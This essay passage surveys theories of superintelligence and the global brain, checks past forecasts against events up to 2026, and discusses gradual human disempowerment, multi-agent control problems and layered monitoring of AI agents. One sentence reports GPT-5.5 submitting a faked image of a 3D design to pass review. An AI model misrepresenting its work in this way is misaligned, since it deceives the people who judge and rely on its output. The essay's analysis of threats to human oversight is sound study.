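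Signal delay also puts a worldwide network at a disadvantage. A signal in optical fibre takes about a fifth of a second to travel to the far side of the Earth and back, a delay hardly anyone minds in a conversation. To a mind running a million times faster than ours, it would feel like more than two days. Bostrom expected that very fast minds would move close together if they wanted to talk to each other. The fastest part of any global brain would then be in one place, and people elsewhere could hardly participate.

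Bostrom nevertheless considered networks and organisations as one of the routes to superintelligence. He thought they were more likely to help people reach it by another route, for instance by making research more efficient, than to become superintelligent in the strong sense themselves. In a passage that organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom's* reproduces, he asks whether the Internet could become "a virtual skull housing an emerging unified super-intellect". He doubted that this would happen by accident, since engineers had found it so difficult to do on purpose. But he could imagine years of small improvements to search engines, data formats and software agents leaving the Web just one ingredient short, so that it might "blaze up" when someone added the last one. He observed that this scenario merges into the ordinary one about artificial intelligence, since the last ingredient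 would presumably be a program.

He also argued that any of the three forms could eventually build the other two, so that an intelligent network could design a superior machine or a superior machine could organise a network. If he is right, which form arrives first matters less for what intelligence can finally achieve than for who controls the next step. People are still part of the system at that point in Heylighen's version, but they may not be in Chalmers's.

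### Goertzel and intelligence without fixed goals

Bostrom's main concern was that a superintelligence might pursue goals that take no account of people. He argued in his "orthogonality thesis" that how intelligent a system is places almost no limit, in principle, on what it might ultimately want. His best-known example is a machine whose only goal is to turn the universe into paperclips. Goertzel (2015) accepts in *Superintelligence*, a long review of Bostrom's book, that machines can far surpass us, but he objects to how Bostrom argues from there.

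Goertzel points out that something possible in principle may be fantastically unlikely. Thermodynamics permits your head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken, for example, but nobody worries about that. He also argues that the first superintelligences won't be a random sample of all possible minds, because they will grow up among people who build, teach and use them. He complains that Bostrom argues carefully that disaster is possible and then writes as though it were probable. One of Bostrom's chapters, for instance, is titled "Is the default outcome doom?", and no chapter asks the same about utopia.

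The complaint is reasonable as a point about probabilities, though Goertzel admits that his own lower estimate is also an intuition. But the orthogonality thesis is only meant to block the inference that a very intelligent machine must also be good, and for that it is enough that the thesis holds in principle. Chalmers had described the same dispute as one between Hume, who thought that a perfectly rational being could want anything, and Kant, who thought that full rationality would make it moral. Chalmers leaned towards Hume but was not certain.

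Goertzel also dislikes Bostrom's suggestion that an international project might develop superintelligence under extreme secrecy, perhaps with its scientists cut off from the world. He prefers open-source development, in which many people build many different AIs. Yet he had also proposed an "AGI Nanny", a machine somewhat smarter than humans that would police dangerous technology until people understood it better, and he concedes that this would be a kind of police state. Chalmers objected that a nanny is harder to build than an ordinary AI of equal intelligence, so by the time it was ready, someone would probably have built a smarter AI that it would have to control.

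Goertzel turns to the Global Brain Institute for an alternative to Bostrom's picture. Two of its researchers, David Weinbaum (also known as Weaver) and Viktoras Veitas, proposed the idea of "open-ended intelligence" in 2015. They describe a population of very different agents that interact, settle their differences locally and become increasingly coordinated, with some groups of agents becoming new individuals. No outside goal guides the process, and its own goals change along with its abilities. Weinbaum and Veitas see this process in evolution, growing brains, slime moulds and human societies.

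Goertzel explains the idea with child development. As children grow, they come to want different things, rather than only getting better at obtaining what they wanted at two. A machine that could never revise its first goals could not develop in this sense, and Goertzel expects such machines to lose out to more flexible ones. He therefore thinks the paperclip machine is unlikely to arise in practice.

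The idea of open-ended intelligence fits people and the Internet better than a single fixed goal, but it does much less to show that the outcome will be safe. A machine that can outgrow its goals can lose kind ones as well as stupid ones. Goertzel argues that if superintelligences compete, the winners may be those willing to create successors quite unlike themselves, which would make concern for humans even less likely to survive. Natural selection is one of Weinbaum and Veitas's own examples of open-ended intelligence, and nearly all the species it has produced are extinct. The definition also covers so much, from fungi to cities, that we cannot use it to tell when a network has become more intelligent than the people in it.

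Like Hibbard, de Garis had noticed that machines could come to dwarf the people in a mixed network. Either the machines must then be held back so that the people still count, or the people become a trivial fraction of the whole. Goertzel replies that superhuman AI need not make humans obsolete, just as humans have not made ants or bacteria obsolete. The comparison is not very comforting, because ants survive without any say in what we build, and builders rarely check a site for their nests.

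He had been blunter in *Creating Internet Intelligence* (2002), which says, in the extract on organism.earth, that the global brain will lead to "the obsolescence of the human race as we know it". The two statements are compatible if most people turn into something else and a few stay as they are. But that would answer de Garis only for those who change, because the rest would still be in the position of the ants.

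### Would the network be conscious?

Heylighen and Bostrom define their networks by what they can do, so a global brain could be superbly intelligent and feel nothing. Spencer had thought that a society has no feelings apart from those of its members. The American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel challenged this in a 2015 article, *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*. Materialism here is the view that people are made entirely of physical stuff and have no immaterial soul. His argument, somewhat simplified, is:

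1. If materialism is true, a being is conscious because of how its matter is organised and what it does.
2. Materialists usually accept that rabbits are conscious, and that aliens built quite differently from us could be.
3. It would be mere prejudice to exclude aliens whose brains are spread out in space or made up of smaller creatures.
4. The United States has the same general features as such aliens. Its parts exchange huge amounts of information, and it defends its borders, pursues goals and keeps track of its own condition.
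5. So a materialist should think that the United States is probably conscious.

For the third step, Schwitzgebel invents "supersquids", whose brains are distributed among detachable limbs that communicate by light signals, and woolly creatures whose heads contain ten million tiny insects instead of neurons. These creatures talk and behave much as we do, and it would seem unfair to deny that they have feelings because of what is inside their heads. Schwitzgebel does not insist on the conclusion. A reader who finds it absurd can take it as a reason to doubt materialism, or to doubt that common sense is a reliable guide to consciousness.

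The same reasoning would apply to the global brain, which has more members than any country. The fourth step is the doubtful one. The supersquid can hold a conversation, and its limbs work together as closely as the parts of our brains do. Speech carries only a few dozen bits a second from one person to another, while around 200 million nerve fibres join the two halves of a brain. A country also speaks mostly through individuals, such as a president or an ambassador, who are conscious whether or not the country is.

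Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, turns this difference into a rule. The theory measures how much a system's parts affect each other as a whole, beyond what they would do separately, and calls the result phi. The higher a system's phi, the more conscious it is. But under the exclusion rule, when one system contains another, only the one with the higher phi is conscious. A person's brain is much more tightly integrated than a country, so the theory implies that the people are conscious and the country is not.

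The rule has a strange consequence for merging minds. Suppose two people each have a phi of 50, in made-up units, and the pair they form has a phi of 5. Under the rule, they are two conscious people. If the connection between their brains is strengthened, as Bernal and Turchin imagined, then at the moment the pair reaches 51, one new mind comes into existence and the two original people cease to be conscious, although hardly anything has changed in either brain. Schwitzgebel finds it hard to accept that a person's consciousness could depend on a larger group in this way. If the rule is right, Turchin's merged soul would put an end to its members instead of preserving them.

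Nobody can test the exclusion rule on a whole brain, let alone a planet, because calculating phi for anything so large takes far too much computation. The rule is also an assumption of the theory, not something anyone has observed. Until there is better evidence, people who doubt that nations have feelings can cite the rule in support of their view but can't use it as proof.

The theory also casts doubt on whether Chalmers's machine would be conscious. Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch argued in 2015 that an ordinary digital computer has almost no phi, whatever program it runs, because of how its circuits are wired. In their view, even a perfect simulation of a human brain on such a computer would experience nothing. Chalmers holds instead that a system with the same functional organisation as a conscious brain is also conscious. If Tononi and Koch are right, a world in which such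 computers had replaced people would contain a great deal of intelligence but almost no experience, the first of the two futures Bostrom described in 2004.

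## How the forecasts have fared, 2020 to 2026

Several of the dates that earlier writers gave have now passed, so people can check their predictions about what machines would do, although nobody can yet measure what a machine feels. The table compares the writers' predictions with the record up to December 2026.

| Prediction | Date given | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Good (1965): an ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not | 2000 | Missed |
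| Moravec (1989): a personal computer performs 10 trillion instructions per second | Late 2020s | Met about ten years early |
| Moravec (1993): robots handle objects first and understand language last | 2000 to 2040 | Wrong order |
| Vinge (1993): the means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023, or 2030 at the latest | First date missed, second still open |
| Goertzel (1990s): the Web becomes a largely autonomous mind | About 2016 | Missed |
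| Kurzweil (2001): $1,000 buys the computing power of a brain | 2023 | Missed by a factor of hundreds |
| Kurzweil: AI can do everything a human can | 2029 | Open |
| Chalmers (2010): human-level AI within thirty years would be a surprise | 2040 | Open |
| Heylighen (2012): AI without a body is at best a sophisticated expert system | None | Wrong |

### Chips, robots and conversation

Moravec's hardware forecast did best. He was right about when the chips would arrive, but he expected too much of them. In 2017 Nvidia sold a $699 graphics card for video games, the GTX 1080 Ti, that did about 11 trillion calculations a second. The comparison with his forecast is rough, because the card reaches this speed only by doing thousands of simple sums at once. A home computer with that card could not do what a brain does, and the strongest models of 2026 run in data centres with far more computing power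 than any home has.

Moravec also got the order of abilities wrong. He expected robots to find their way around and handle objects by 2010, and to reason and understand language only after 2030. But the usual household robot in 2010 was a vacuum cleaner that couldn't handle objects, and programs can already prove theorems. The mistake is odd because he had pointed out in *Mind Children* that it is easier to make a computer do well on intelligence tests than to give it the perception and movement of a one-year-old. Robots are now catching up with help from programs that learned language first. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the newsletter writer thezvi describes robots that solved a puzzle cube and unscrewed a bottle cap while controlled by Claude Fable 5.2, a general-purpose model that Anthropic released in November 2026.

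Kurzweil's forecast that $1,000 would buy 20 million billion calculations a second by 2023 was far too high. Nvidia's best gaming card that year, the RTX 4090, cost $1,599 and did about 83 trillion, or roughly a four-hundredth of the forecast per dollar. Even with its lowest-precision arithmetic, the card fell short by a factor of more than ten. Kurzweil also expected computing power for a given price to double every year. The RTX 5090 of early 2025 did about 105 trillion calculations a second for $1,999, about three times as many per dollar as the 2017 card, whereas yearly doubling would have given more than 200 times as many. AI improved anyway, because researchers found better methods and companies spent billions of dollars on computing.

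Kurzweil's prediction that a computer would pass Turing's test by 2029 is still open. In 2002 he bet on it against the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. Their bet requires each judge to interview each candidate for two hours, which is harder than the popular version of the test. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) treats the popular version as already passed and notes how little daily life changed. Nothing like a singularity followed, although people had talked about this milestone for decades.

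Nobody in 2023 could have built the superhuman intelligence Vinge described, so it is too generous to say that the means to create it existed by then. His defenders might still say so, since much of the later progress came from developing the methods available in 2023. His outer limit was 2030, which is still four years away.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Heylighen thought that an AI without a body could be at best a sophisticated expert system, a program that applies rules collected from specialists, because it would only have knowledge borrowed from people. Mathematics has provided the clearest evidence against this view.

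In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that certain points where a function equals zero all lie on one line, which would reveal a great deal about how the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he found with the company's model, Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Two independent groups of Lean specialists confirmed it the next day, according to the Hindustan Times article *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

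Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes how Alpöge and Claude divided the work on the proof over about six weeks. Alpöge steered the search towards certain approaches, and Claude proposed and developed the arguments. By the final stages Claude was far ahead of him, and he does not yet understand all of the proof. The proof also covers a more general hypothesis about a family of related functions, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

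No specialist could have supplied the rules for this, because no specialist knew how to do it. In October, OpenAI had used AI to prove a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times that the earlier proof combined many things people had already experimented with, but that the new one seemed different at first glance.

Heylighen's point about feedback from the world has held up better than his conclusion. The proof checker Lean gives a program instant and perfect feedback on whether a step in a proof is valid, much as the rules of Go did for AlphaGo Zero. A program that designs a kitchen or advises a minister gets no comparable feedback.

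The theorem itself is also within human ability if a draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo is correct. He wrote the 900-page draft alone, without AI, and mathematicians learned of it on the day of the announcement. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that others are still working through it.

### Freelance projects and research tasks

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects that clients had paid for, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The projects had taken professionals a median of 11.5 hours each. Human judges compare an agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 percent by July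 2026, and in November Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2.

The models account for only part of this rise. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese account of the July results, reports that Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project, three times its rivals' limit. Under a new arrangement, a second agent also inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. Human judges are still necessary, because AI judges rated GPT-5.5 nearly three times too high. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake picture of a three-dimensional design, and a judge could detect the fake only by opening the design itself.

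OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how well AI agents do the company's own research. In October, agents completed an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

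Part of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to give the agents, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) points out. Suppose agents succeed at 40 percent of easy tasks and 10 percent of hard ones. If researchers give them equal numbers of each, the overall success rate is 25 percent. If nine tasks in ten are easy, it is 37 percent, even though the agents have not improved.

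The most important question for Good's intelligence explosion is whether the machines have ideas of their own. The researchers responsible for the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra in November, one of them credited Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with key insights. Another said their own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. These are only early signs of the process Good described. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) adds that agents still struggle to plan experiments and judge results, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

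### What still goes wrong

AI judges have trouble with the Remote Labor Index for a reason that also helps to explain why the agents fail. Judging a project fairly means opening the files in the right professional software, operating it and deciding as a paying client would. According to 新智元, current agents are weakest at this. That may lend some support to Heylighen's view, since a program without a body has had little practice at handling things and looking at the result.

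Small error rates also add up over a long job. An agent that gets each step right 97 percent of the time will complete only 54 percent of twenty-step jobs successfully if a single uncorrected mistake ruins the result. Agents can find and fix some of their own mistakes, which is presumably why adding a second agent to inspect the work helped on the Remote Labor Index. But length explains only part of the failures. In programming, tasks that take people longer tend to be harder for AI, but 新智元 reports that this pattern does not hold on the index.

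The research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of employees. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

### How much of superintelligence this is

AI now greatly exceeds nearly everyone in parts of mathematics, but a superintelligence would have to do so in virtually all domains. The freelance projects and Epoch's tasks show that AI is still some way from that. The proof also looks a little like the work of Bostrom's quality superintelligence, which does intellectual work that people cannot do in practice. But the proof is hard to understand partly because nobody can read 17 million lines, and people may be able to understand a shorter version.

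Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", in a post that Understanding AI quotes. The same article raises the possibility that the ability to solve the hardest mathematical problems does not carry over to tasks like planning a wedding. The record partly supports both views. AI's progress in mathematics is well ahead of its progress elsewhere, but scores have also risen very quickly on the Remote Labor Index, which covers drawings, videos and sound.

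Whether current models count as AGI depends on who they are compared with. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI", according to thezvi. Fable 5.2 fails nearly six in ten of the freelance projects, but so would almost any single person, because few architects can also animate a film and edit its sound. The model does much better than one average adult but worse than a team of specialists, which it would have to match to meet the stricter standard for AGI.

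### When experts expect the rest

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. As a test, he has suggested training a program only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could work out general relativity. His co-founder Shane Legg puts the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 above 50 percent, provisionally at 65 percent, Digg reported in November. Legg's view has changed little since 2011, when he gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028.

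An older and much larger survey gave later dates. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that every occupation could be fully automated by 2116.

The forecast dates depend heavily on the question asked. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that outperformed people at every task should be able to do every job, yet the survey's dates for these two milestones are 69 years apart. Legg's milestone is easier than either because it requires only that AI can do what people typically can. Someone could consistently expect Minimal AGI in 2027 and AI that outperforms people at every task in 2047. The researchers answered in 2023, whereas Hassabis and Legg have seen the progress since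 then and know about unreleased models. But Hassabis and Legg also work for a company that benefits when people expect AGI soon.

When the researchers gave the date of 2047, it was 24 years away, within the range of 15 to 25 years that Armstrong and Sotala often found in older predictions. That is a reason to suspect that the date partly expresses a feeling of "not soon", though it could still be right. The dates Hassabis and Legg have given can at least be checked before the end of the decade.

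### Wages, call centres and output per hour

Humans could become economically obsolete even if AI does not outperform them at everything. One measure of workers' economic role is the share of national income they receive. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues note in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this share has stayed at around 60 percent in the United States for over a century.

Wages should fall as a share of national income if machines replace workers, but the share can also fall for other reasons. Suppose wages are 52 out of a national income of 100. If wages rise to 54 while income rises to 110, their share falls to 49 percent, even though workers earn more and nobody has lost a job. High profits in a few industries can produce this pattern.

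Call centres are a natural place to look for machines replacing people, since chatbots do much the same work, but changes in staff numbers there can overstate or understate the replacement. If a bank closes a call centre after buying a chatbot, some of the calls may have gone to staff in a cheaper country rather than to the chatbot. If the number of calls doubles while chatbots answer half of them, the staff stays the same size although machines do half the work.

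If machines were replacing workers throughout the economy, output per hour of human work should jump. If hours fell by a tenth and output stayed the same, output per hour would rise by 11 percent. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that it rose 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, at the low end of the range for the previous two years. This is good evidence against mass replacement so far, but it is weak evidence about particular jobs. Software could eliminate an occupation that accounts for 2 percent of all working hours, and the only effect on output per hour would be a one-time rise of about 2 percent.

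Rising wages would not prove that workers are safe, because workers could do very well for years before becoming unnecessary. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model in which wages grow as machines take over more tasks, then collapse shortly before machines can do them all. For example, if AI made designing a house almost free, people would order more houses, so bricklayers would become scarce and earn more until a machine could lay bricks too.

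### Gradual disempowerment

The larger worry is what happens to people's power once nobody needs their work. Kaczynski's passage, which had disturbed Joy, described people who depend on machines until they can't switch them off. Kulveit and colleagues explain how this could happen to whole institutions without any AI seizing power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees it.
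2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot function without people's work and thought.
3. If AI does the work and the thinking, people lose influence of both kinds.
4. Institutions already reward some things that harm people, and AI systems will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one institution spreads to others, as when a rich industry buys political influence.
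6. People eventually cannot command resources or affect decisions, and may even lose the means to stay alive.

Competition drives the process in the economy. A firm whose managers review every decision will lose business to a faster one that lets AI decide. Students stop training for work they expect machines to take over, which leaves employers with fewer skilled people and another reason to automate. At first people may grow richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. Later, AI-run businesses could outbid them for land and energy, making food and housing expensive even though entertainment costs almost nothing. In 2004 Bostrom had described a similar competition between uploads, but Kulveit and colleagues start from ordinary firms and AI systems.

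States have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that wants a productive workforce has reason to build schools, and one that orders its troops to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse, a risk that automated weapons would remove. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on taxes and tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

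Culture has also depended on people to keep it alive, so a custom that ruins the communities that follow it tends to disappear with them. AI systems could keep such a custom going. A small example of this kind of persistence began in 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed a volatile personality under the name Sydney. Users posted their conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the texts ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models can now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

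The fifth step also creates a problem for Moravec's plan to tax robot companies and give everyone a pension. The pension would solve the economic problem but make the political one worse, because people would depend on the state for their income when it no longer relied on them for revenue.

The argument is strong because it does not depend on a malicious machine or a sudden leap in ability. Its weakest point is the third step. Being needed has never guaranteed good treatment, since plantation owners needed their slaves, and not every government neglects people it does not need. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Norway stayed democratic after it became rich from oil, though its democratic institutions were already strong when it found the oil. This suggests that people's bargaining power depends on laws and habits as well as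 their usefulness. Those laws and habits may last a long time, but nobody has seen them tested in a country where almost no one's work is needed.

### Would people let it happen?

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks people would resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse and show a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. In his view, strikes, movements and political conflict could slow the process, reverse it or change its direction. He uses "social singularity" for a break in society that is caused by the expectation of superhuman AI and could come before the AI itself.

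Jedlička is right that people rarely accept large losses quietly, but Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They argue it would be hard to organise because companies that profit from AI can use their money to influence laws and opinion, and because a country that holds back may fall behind its rivals. They also propose taxes on AI revenue and mandatory human oversight, though mostly as stopgaps. Jedlička's objection makes a smooth decline less likely, but conflict could also speed up the decline, because a government that fears an uprising has more reason to automate its police.

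Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of transhumanism, raises the prospect of violence in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026). The essay criticizes "AI 2040", a scenario in which people willingly hand all power to trustworthy superintelligences. Torres argues that its supporters have not thought through how the handover would happen when nearly all of the world's 8.3 billion people do not want it, and thinks that learning more about the promised utopia would not change those people's minds. The essay describes violence as something that might happen and does not call for anything beyond debate and persuasion.

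No survey supports the claim that almost literally everyone is opposed, but a planned handover would surely meet fierce resistance, which is why De Garis expected a war. The objection is weaker against gradual disempowerment, in which nobody announces a handover. When a town council buys software to assess benefit claims, it does not ask residents whether they want AI to rule them, and few residents would fiercely resist the purchase. By the time thousands of such decisions added up to a loss of control, people might have no single decision left to oppose.

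Another objection is that people could own the machines and live on the profits. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's reply that England's landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But many of the aristocrats' descendants stayed comfortable for generations, so the example is better evidence that people would lose influence than that they would lose their livelihoods.

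### What would count as evidence

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital. They would also track how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much money they spend without supervision, and how much popular culture people still create. These figures would show whether AI is replacing people, which is half of the argument, but not whether a country still does what its citizens want. It could do so even after automating nearly everything.

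Researchers could test the other half by tracking governments as their revenue moves from taxes on wages to taxes on AI companies. If those governments then ignored majority opinion more often or spent less on schools and health, the argument would gain considerable support. If policy kept following voters for a decade or two after the change, the third step would look wrong. It would also help to know how often organisations return a decision to people after an AI system gets a bad result, and whether they still have people who can make it.

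OpenAI is an early case, since its agents already do much of the daily work of research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people there still set the priorities, assess the results and decide what to release. The company also paused some training after a security incident in July, so its managers can still stop the machines. But when OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its staff. Teams that value their agents this highly have a strong reason not to switch them off, even though they still can.

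## People and AI models as one network, 2023 to 2026

Bollen and Heylighen's experimental network of the 1990s learned which words belong together, but its users still had to read the pages and draw their own conclusions. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people could ask a question of a program that had learned from a large part of the Web and get an answer in sentences. Companies soon built such programs into search engines, email and phones, and many train new versions partly on what users type. Knowledge now passes from people to the models and back, roughly as Heylighen had hoped. But he defined the global brain as a system that nobody controls, and a few companies own the most capable models.

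### Schneider's Global Brain Argument

The American philosopher Susan Schneider updated the idea in lectures at the University of Lisbon in June 2024. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, sets out an argument with four premises:

1. AI keeps getting smarter until there are one or more "hyperintelligent" systems.
2. At least one of these is a global brain, with an integrated presence across the Internet that includes the leading apps and search engines or cooperates with them.
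3. People connect to it as two-way nodes.
4. If all this happens, the connected people become part of a global brain.

She concludes that connected people become part of a global brain.

Schneider uses "savant system" to mean an AI with some abilities far beyond any person's and some serious defects. A chatbot can write ten pages in seconds, but it also produces made-up facts and answers tailored to what users want to hear. Hyperintelligence covers both savant systems and superintelligence, so Schneider counts the first premise as already true. She adds that a savant system might become superintelligent without ever matching a human, since no designer would slow it down just to make it more like us.

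A node is anything that supplies data to the system or does part of its processing. A camera that films a beach is a one-way node because it only sends data. A two-way node also receives feedback and changes its behaviour in response. Someone with a brain implant might be a two-way node, and someone who watches videos on a phone already is one. The video service uses their viewing history to choose the next video, which affects what they watch after that.

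Schneider's global brain is a hyperintelligent system whose many parts adapt to each other, as in an economy, so the whole can behave in ways nobody would expect from the parts. It draws on much of the Internet's content and has many of a brain's abilities, such as memory and attention. Its nodes include data centres, sensors and human users. It is "leashed" if an organisation controls it and autonomous if it sets its own goals and acts on them. Schneider does not claim that it would be conscious or that the whole Internet would form one mind.

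The conclusion follows from the premises, largely because the definition counts human users among the nodes. If such a system exists, its users are automatically part of it, so the argument depends on whether one exists. Schneider thinks this is hard to determine, partly because governments may run secret systems that draw on the public ones. When she finished the paper in January 2025, she expected the second premise to be true within five to ten years if current trends continued.

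That forecast will be difficult to check because her conditions are matters of degree and she sets no threshold for them. Her main example is Alphabet, whose search engine, email, maps and translation service share data and models. She puts Google's share of all searches at about 92 percent. Without a threshold, it is unclear what Alphabet still lacks to count as a leashed global brain.

It is also easy to qualify as a two-way node. A modern traffic light counts the waiting cars and adjusts its timing, and some drivers respond by taking another road. These drivers are in a feedback loop with the light, but they have not joined a mind in any interesting sense. People could therefore be part of Schneider's global brain and remain as independent as they are now.

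She worries about how strongly the feedback steers them. She points out that cells lose some of their freedom when they form an animal, and she expects people to lose some of theirs as they come to rely on chatbots for work, advice and company. Social media companies already know how to hold attention by provoking emotion, and a chatbot with information about its user could do this better. She compares the danger to the story of the frog that doesn't notice the water slowly getting hotter, though she admits a real frog would apparently jump out.

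### The megasystem control problem

Most work on AI safety deals with one system at a time. A company tests its own model, finds a fault and corrects it. Schneider and her colleague Kyle Kilian pointed out in 2023 that this approach leaves out what happens when services built by different and often competing organisations interact. Together, the services may behave in ways that no owner designed or has the authority to stop. Schneider calls this the megasystem control problem.

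In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon let programs set their prices for *The Making of a Fly*, a biology textbook. One program always charged 0.9983 times the other seller's price, to be slightly cheaper, while the other always charged about 1.27 times its competitor's. Either rule would have been harmless alone, but together they raised the price by about 27 percent in every round, until the book cost more than $23 million.

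This price was obviously absurd, and two programs are easy to trace. Schneider expects errors in a large network of AI services to be harder to notice and harder to trace. One app can pass data to several networks that each use it differently, so even specialists may be unable to tell where one system ends and another begins. A user might then be unable to find out which systems were influencing them, let alone object.

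Her own evidence for unplanned behaviour is an OpenAI experiment in which teams of programs playing hide-and-seek learned to hoard objects to gain an advantage. But those programs trained together on a single game, unlike unrelated services interacting on the Internet. The booksellers' programs are a closer comparison, although they also show that such a failure can be harmless.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, propose four layers of defence: rules for the markets in which AI agents trade, safety measures inside each agent, monitoring, and regulation. They note that the layers can make up for each other's failures only if those failures have largely unrelated causes. If each layer stops 90 percent of harmful actions, one in 10,000 gets through when the failures are independent, but one in ten gets through when all four layers miss the same actions.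 Shared failures are a concern when the programs that monitor the agents use the same few language models as the agents themselves.

### Societies of agents

Tomašev and his colleagues at Google DeepMind think that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is generally intelligent. In their example, an agent producing a financial report uses a second agent to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to write code to analyse them, then combines the results. None of the agents could have done the whole job alone. The researchers expect businesses to prefer such teams because a cheap specialist is good enough for most tasks.

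A patchwork AGI might emerge unnoticed because there would be no single new model to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across a wide range of subjects.

They describe two very different roles for people. In one, people direct the agents and check their work. In the other, the agents set the objectives and hire people for narrow specialist jobs or manual tasks. The same software could support either arrangement, so a network could move from one to the other without a technical breakthrough. Human independence depends more on whether people still decide the network's purpose than on whether they are part of it.

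Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, reject the idea that a single machine will improve itself until it surpasses everyone. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence, such as language and writing, came from connecting minds rather than improving individual brains. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounting system did for the whole economy, and in that sense the system was more intelligent than the scribe.

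Researchers have found the same pattern inside AI models. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce internal debates between different viewpoints, with questions and corrections, although nobody trained them to do this. When researchers deliberately strengthened this behavior, the models did better on hard problems.

Evans and colleagues therefore expect the next leap to come from mixed groups of people and AI agents. They propose regulating these groups through institutions, much as courts and markets regulate people. For example, a labour department's AI might check a company's hiring program for discrimination. Evans and colleagues insist that people will stay involved.

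The historical argument is plausible, but it does not support this last claim. When a model argues with itself, the exchange is social but involves no people. Evans and colleagues also say that a court works because "judge" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. That would make a human judge easier to replace. They foresee eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions of agents and eventually trillions. With one trillion agents, people would make up less than 1 percent of the participants. A law could reserve certain roles for people, but social intelligence does not require such a law, so somebody would have to want it.

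### Weyl, Goertzel and the old superintelligence

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, told an audience at Harvard in November 2025 that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. Harvard's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* reports that he counts corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as superintelligences because they can do things no individual can. He argues that separating AI from people makes it dangerous, because it loses the feedback that would keep it in balance, and less useful, because it is no longer part of how people work.

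His example is kaizen, the Japanese practice of continuous improvement in factories. Nobody can teach every worker everything about making a car, so managers select the most relevant information about the whole process, and workers can use it to improve their own step.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, use large organisations in almost the opposite way in *From AGI to ASI*. For them, a superintelligence is a system more capable than a large organisation of humans, so a corporation is the benchmark rather than an example. This fits the usual meaning of superintelligence better, because a corporation is not better than people at virtually everything. A car company can build a car that no employee could build alone, but it would probably write worse poetry than the best poet it employs.

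Weyl is right that much of what we call human ability belongs to groups. But the old superintelligences consisted of people because nothing else could do the thinking. Kaizen shows that well-informed workers improve production, but a well-informed robot might do the same. Membership also didn't always leave people independent, since many religions and companies have demanded a good deal of obedience.

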